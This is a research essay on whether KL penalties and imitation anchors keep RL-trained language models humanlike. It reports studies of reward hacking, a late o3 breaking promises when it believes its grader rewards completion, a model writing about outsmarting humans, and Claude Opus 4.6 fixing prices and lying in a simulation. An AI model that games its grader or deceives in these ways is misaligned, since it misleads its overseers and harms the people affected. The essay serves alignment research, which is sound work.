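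### Can a model stay close and still misbehave?

A KL penalty limits how far a model moves from its anchor, but the anchor is only an imitation of people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that the penalty can therefore allow behaviour that no person would choose.

Suppose a trusted person never takes a certain harmful action. Limited data can't rule the action out, so an imitator trained on it gives the action a probability of 0.1%. The KL divergence from the person to the imitator, which imitation learning minimises, is then only 0.001 nats. An agent penalised for diverging from the imitator can raise the probability to 1% while diverging from it by about 0.014 nats. But the divergence from the agent to the person is infinite, because the agent sometimes does what the person never would.

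Their main theorem concerns situations the imitator has never seen. They study an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every possible explanation of the human data and gives simpler ones more weight. One explanation is that people behave normally until some new event occurs and then do whatever earns the most reward. Nothing in the data contradicts this, because the event has not happened yet.

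If the imitator gives this explanation a weight of one in a million, an agent that waits for the event and then pursues reward incurs a total penalty of at most 13.8 nats, however long it continues. The penalty does not keep growing because, after a few such actions, the imitator updates and predicts more of them. Collecting more human data barely helps, since simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues compare this to driverless cars, which still encounter new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

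The theorem assumes an ideal imitator and an agent capable of finding such a strategy, and Cohen and colleagues say that current systems are too weak to fail in exactly this way. They also fine-tuned the language model Mixtral with a KL penalty. The original model still assigned some probability to simple behaviour, and the trained version exploited this. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic. The experiment supports most of their argument but does not establish that the highest-reward strategies are simple, which the argument also requires.

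They do not blame the KL divergence itself, and they show that another common measure of distance would do worse. They propose a more cautious imitator that asks a person for help when it is unsure what people would do. An agent kept close to this imitator would have less uncertainty to exploit. Like the ideal Bayesian imitator, the cautious imitator would take too much computation to run exactly, so they have not tested it.

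### When the reward is wrong

A penalty can also fail because of errors in the reward. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the reward as a response's true value plus an error, and study what happens as the model finds responses with ever larger errors. The outcome depends on how rare such responses are under the starting model. Extreme errors are rare even in a heavy-tailed distribution, but their probability falls much more slowly than in a light-tailed one as the errors grow.

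For example, suppose a model moves 0.1% of its probability to worthless responses that the reward overrates by 10,000 points, which raises its average reward by 10 points. If the starting model produced such responses once in 100 million attempts, as it might with heavy-tailed errors, this change moves the model only about 0.01 nats from where it started. If their probability was e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, as with an exponential tail, the same change moves it about 10 nats. With heavy-tailed errors, a model can therefore get an enormous reward while staying very close to the starting model and being no more useful. Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are light-tailed, loosening the penalty lets the best policy become as useful as the developer likes.

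They then tested existing reward models and found errors consistent with light tails, so this failure may not affect current training. They warn that future rewards could have heavy-tailed errors, which are common in real-world data. Rewards for checkable answers, like those R1-Zero received, can't have this problem in the same form because they have a fixed maximum, though a model can still get the maximum by fooling the checker.

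A model can still exploit a light-tailed learned reward when the penalty is weak. When DeepSeek trained a model using its helpfulness reward model, the reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell. DeepSeek therefore limited rewards based on human preferences to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final training stage.

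## From game conventions to human values: the argument and the objections

Human text shows people keeping promises and sharing with each other, as well as the moves and wording they choose, and a model that learns from it may learn to do the same. If reinforcement learning can remove a Diplomacy agent's human habits, it might also remove a language model's honesty or kindness. Writers on AI safety disagree about how far this analogy holds, and some recent experiments provide evidence about it.

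### The argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Human-like behaviour in AI systems comes from imitating people.
2. Reinforcement learning keeps that behaviour only where a reward or a penalty supports it.
3. Developers are doing more and more training that rewards outcomes, such as correct answers.
4. Dispositions that models learned from people, including any kindness towards people, may therefore fade.

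Premise 1 is too strong. AlphaGo Zero matched 49% of professional moves without seeing a human game, because the rules of Go reward many of the moves people play. The argument therefore applies only to behaviour that training would not produce by itself. Kindness may belong in this group. Nate Soares argues in *Niceness is unnatural* (2022) that empathy seems to depend on quirks of human beings, so a very different mind probably wouldn't develop anything people would recognise as niceness.

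The games provide the best evidence for premise 2. DNVI, the Diplomacy agent that started as a human clone and trained without an anchor, became worse at predicting human moves. In Hanabi, training without a penalty halved a clone's accuracy.

Premise 3 describes the AI industry. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading developers are massively scaling up reinforcement learning. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, developers of reasoning models often dropped the KL penalty. Limits on drift are now returning, but they keep a model close to the version that produced its latest training responses, not to its starting point.

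Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, accepts premise 1 for today's language models. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he attributes their competent behaviour largely to imitation, and that of human brains entirely to reinforcement learning. He expects future AI to work more like a brain and, without a conceptual breakthrough, to be "not even 'slightly nice'". This prediction is not about language models, which he calls "profoundly different" from the agents he has in mind in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026; ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). A commenter on that post notes that optimists would expect language models to keep human-like goals even after much more reinforcement learning, because they start from imitation.

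### Language models start from human characters

Anthropic researchers have developed the optimists' position in most detail. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that a language model learns from text to simulate many characters, or personas, and that later training mostly selects and refines one of them, the Assistant that users talk to. They contrast language models with the programs that learned chess, shogi and Go from random play. Those programs also pursue goals, but their behaviour can't come from human characters because their training included none.

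Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect the human character to last. First, later training may mostly draw out abilities the model already has, though they describe the evidence for this as mixed. In one study, models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in their training text, but in another, small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch. Second, reusing a character is easier than building new goal-directed behaviour. Developers mostly reward behaviour that a helpful, knowledgeable person could show, so a human-like character already fits the task.

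DNVI is a closer comparison to a language model than AlphaZero is, because it first learned from human play. But it learned from about 46,000 games of Diplomacy and then trained for a single score in that game. A language model first learns from a far wider range of human behaviour, and most of its later training takes the form of conversations.

Some effects of this early learning survive later training. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built on different language models differed in how they weighed agency against communion, roughly individual achievement against relationships with others. The difference appeared even when the preference data and training process were identical, and it was "surprisingly durable" across different sources and amounts of data. The study supports the claim that early learning lasts, but it trained its reward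 models on examples of human preferences and did not test whether values survive long training on outcomes.

Marks and colleagues expect their first reason to weaken as developers scale up later training. They say their theory did not seem to become less useful during 2025, when such training grew substantially, but this is only their impression.

Bostock (2026), in *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, accepts the persona theory for current models but expects it to fail for much more capable ones. A language model has never seen text by a real superintelligence, so if reinforcement learning makes it one, it will have to extrapolate how its character would think. Bostock argues that people would not choose to grow wiser by doing "programming and maths problems while being given heroin and electric shocks", so he sees no reason for the values this training produces to match those people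 would reach by reflecting and learning in their own way.

Bostock describes how this might happen in the comments on his post. Suppose a model reasons about as well as a person with an IQ of 160, and its attempts vary in quality by chance. The parts of the network that learned to predict human writing are more active in the weaker attempts, because the training text has many examples at that level and almost none at the level of the better attempts. When training rewards the better attempts, it weakens those human-like parts.

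A commenter, Fiora, agrees that training would weaken the sources of human error, such as distraction and motivated reasoning, but thinks it would also strengthen human traits such as diligence. On this view, most of what the model gained would be ways to solve problems rather than goals of its own. Fiora worries more that rewarding relentless reasoning could strengthen another character found in the training text, the single-minded AI of science fiction. One suggested remedy is to alternate outcome-based training with training on good character. Lowe and colleagues found that a similar schedule worked in their language games.

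Bostock and Fiora are speculating about systems that don't exist yet. The games show at least that greater skill doesn't always require abandoning human habits. In Diplomacy, one version of Jacob and colleagues' agent played better than the human clone while predicting people about as well. But that agent had a permanent anchor, which much of the training described in premise 3 lacks.

### A convention is free to keep, but a value may not be

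Conventions are arbitrary in a way that honesty and kindness are not, so an obvious objection to the analogy is that training can change an agent's conventions without threatening its values.

The difference this objection points out is real, but it can make a value harder to keep than a convention. Suppose people follow a convention 99% of the time, although an alternative would earn the same reward. They also keep their promises 99% of the time, although breaking one would earn 0.1 points more. For an agent anchored to these people's behavior, the piKL formula gives the following probabilities.

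| λ | Abandons the convention | Breaks the promise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.1% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 2.7% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 99.6% |

The agent keeps the convention at every λ, but it keeps the promise only if the penalty outweighs what it gains by breaking it. Some values increase the agent's reward, as honesty does when partners remember a lie and stop cooperating. The values most at risk are those that reduce the agent's reward and that nobody enforces.

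*Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026), an experiment on cooperation, includes both kinds of case. It compared three versions of each of seven language models: the pretrained base model, a version fine-tuned on example answers, and a final version trained on preferences or rewards. Copies of each version played social dilemmas together for 200 rounds. The table shows how often they chose the cooperative action when they could see the last 40 rounds. For most of the models, the final training stage used preferences between answers, but DeepSeekMath's used reinforcement learning on mathematics, so the last three columns show it separately.

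| Cooperative action | Base | After examples | Final | DeepSeekMath, base | After examples | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Join a project that pays only if enough others join | 87% | 76% | 78% | 99% | 82% | 75% |
| Pay for a benefit that needs only one volunteer | 76% | 47% | 40% | 97% | 41% | 14% |
| Take less from a shared resource | 65% | 31% | 23% | 91% | 59% | 22% |
| Pay into a pot that everyone shares | 58% | 38% | 37% | 99% | 36% | 4% |
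| Pay to give points to the other players | 54% | 14% | 10% | 96% | 9% | 4% |

The joint project is the most like a convention, since joining is the best choice if enough others join. Cooperation fell only slightly there, and fell most in the game where players pay to help others, which never earns them more in the current round. In most games, the trained versions also reacted more strongly than the base models when cooperation became more expensive. These results fit the idea that training weakens costly cooperation more than conventions.

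But these results do not show that reinforcement learning is the main cause. Most of the decline came when the models learned from example answers, a form of imitation. The pretrained models are also a poor baseline for human kindness. Three of them, including DeepSeekMath, paid into the shared pot at least 98% of the time, almost regardless of the cost. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports cooperation rates from 1.5% to 71.5% across language models, and finds that the most cooperative models exceed any rate sustained by a representative human sample. A model that cooperates 99% of the time may be following a pattern in how it completes text. In a seventh game, where players do best together by claiming high amounts, training raised the average claim, making play more cooperative.

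Liu and colleagues also varied how many past rounds the models could see. Showing 40 rounds instead of two lowered average cooperation by about 1 point in the base models, 8 points after training on examples and 11 points in the final versions. They suggest that a player who withdraws after a partner's selfish move may prompt that partner to withdraw too. Contributions also decline in human experiments, partly because people give somewhat less than others do, so some of the trained models' extra decline may be a human-like response.

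Another model in the study, Nemotron-Cascade, shows the effects of training on outcomes most clearly because its developer released a version after each stage. Its average cooperation across six games was 54% before any later training and 39% after training on human preferences. Reinforcement learning on following instructions raised it to 56%. The next three stages rewarded correct mathematics, working code and software repairs, and cooperation stayed near that level, at 58%, 56% and 54%. This stability counts against the analogy, while DeepSeekMath's fall from 36% to 4% in the shared-pot game supports it. One model on each side is too few to show which result is typical.

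Earlier comparisons between models support the analogy, but their designs are weaker. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) found that reasoning models cooperated less than non-reasoning models from the same developers, including OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic. Groups with more copies of o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, also earned less in total. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), models could also choose to join a group that could punish free riders. Reasoning models often kept their money while others contributed, but non-reasoning models almost never did. The models compared in these studies may differ in more than their training on outcomes, and writing out a chain of reasoning before choosing could itself reduce cooperation.

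### Fixed graders instead of drifting partners

Developers usually train a language model with a fixed answer checker or reward model, not with partners that drift along with it. DNVI's drift may therefore be weak evidence about language models.

Some language models do train by a form of self-play, though. A 2025 forum post, *Absolute Zero*, discusses a method in which one model invents tasks and learns to solve them, without a human-curated dataset. The method reached leading scores in coding and mathematics at the time. During training, one version based on Llama wrote about wanting to "outsmart" other machines and less intelligent humans. One alarming passage from a model that had already learned from human text does not show that self-play removed a human disposition.

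Fixed graders have a different problem, which is that a model can learn what they reward. Lewis and colleagues trained bots with a frozen negotiating partner, and the bots learned to exploit it, then did worse with people. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether something similar happens to honesty. They used early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training.

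The researchers gave the models false beliefs about their grader, the automated process that scores their answers, by fine-tuning two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewarded completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other copy's documents implied that the grader rewarded honesty while the leadership preferred completing tasks. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. Each rate comes from about 300 attempts.

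| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended far more on what it believed the grader wanted. When it believed honesty would be rewarded, it kept the promise more often than the early version did, so training had not removed its ability to act honestly. The researchers also ran 14 tests of beliefs about preferred coding style, such as which quotation marks to use. Later versions followed the grader's supposed preferences more, but the effect of changing users' supposed preferences relative to leadership's stayed roughly constant. This makes it less likely that the late version had simply become more responsive to any belief.

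The experiment supports premise 2 for one important disposition, although not because training erased what the model had learned about how people behave. After more training, the model's honesty depended more on the expectation of reward. The test did not measure whether promise-breaking became more common during training. The invented documents also made honesty more prominent, which probably lowered all four rates. The run left out safety training, so the results do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

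### Human behaviour without human motives

An anchor rewards an agent for acting as people do, whatever causes the behaviour. Diplodocus supported other players' units as a friendly person might, then attacked when they relaxed. A model could likewise keep its polite wording without any concern for the person it is talking to. Højmark and colleagues similarly point out that a model that shares its developers' goals behaves the same as one whose only goal is the grader's approval, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Their method works by making the developers' goals conflict with what the grader approves.

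Marks and colleagues would reply that imitating a person in enough detail means copying something that works like a motive. When researchers activate the parts of a network that respond to secrecy or sycophancy in human text, the Assistant behaves secretively or sycophantically. In another test, researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a coin flip would decide its task. Heads meant an easy probability question, and tails meant helping to poison a city's water. The model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across many variants, the pretrained model it was built from usually gave the two about equal probability.

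The model was writing the user's words here, not its own reply, so its preference extended beyond the answers developers had trained it to give. But the preference appeared only after later training, so it shows that such training can create a broad aversion to harm, not that kindness learned from people survives.

If models do inherit human motives, they will inherit bad ones too. Soares points out that power corrupts people as well. Marks and colleagues expect dangerous behaviour in language models to come from familiar traits such as ambition, paranoia and resentment. They find this somewhat reassuring because researchers would know what to look for. In one simulation, developers told Claude Opus 4.6 to maximise a business's profits, and it fixed prices with competitors and lied in negotiations.

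Training with a light penalty for departing from human play can remove some human faults. In Hanabi, piKL avoided many of the human clone's blunders because they lowered the score. But this method doesn't protect against price-fixing. People sometimes fix prices, and doing so raises profits, so both the anchor and the reward would favour it. Preventing it requires a better reward or better examples to imitate.

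Marks and colleagues suggest adding stories about admirable AI systems to the training text. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested a version of this idea. The researchers trained one copy of a pretrained model, about the size of o4-mini, on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behave well. They trained a second copy on the same number of documents about AI systems that behave badly, and a third on neither. All three then went through the same further training on example answers and reinforcement learning in mathematics, coding and reasoning, but none received safety training.

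On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the copies still differed in the expected order, though by less than in an earlier study. The difference mostly disappeared on less similar tests. In realistic conversations, the copy that had read about bad behaviour usually did about as well as the one that had read about good behaviour, and on one test it did better. When the copies acted as agents, the average scores of all three did not differ significantly.

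This result partly supports the analogy, because dispositions added before reinforcement learning had little effect afterwards. However, the documents may never have influenced behaviour far from their subject matter. They also totalled only 340 million tokens, so the experiment provides little evidence about dispositions that a model picks up from all of its training text.

The conversation tests also produced evidence against the analogy. During reinforcement learning, scores rose on six of the seven tests, including those for deception and harmful advice, although the training did not directly reward good conduct. If training on outcomes steadily reduced human-derived decency, these scores should have fallen. But scores could also rise because a model has become better at working out what evaluators want, as Højmark and colleagues warn. Repeating their belief experiment on these three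 copies would help show whether the improvement depends on what the models expect a grader to reward.
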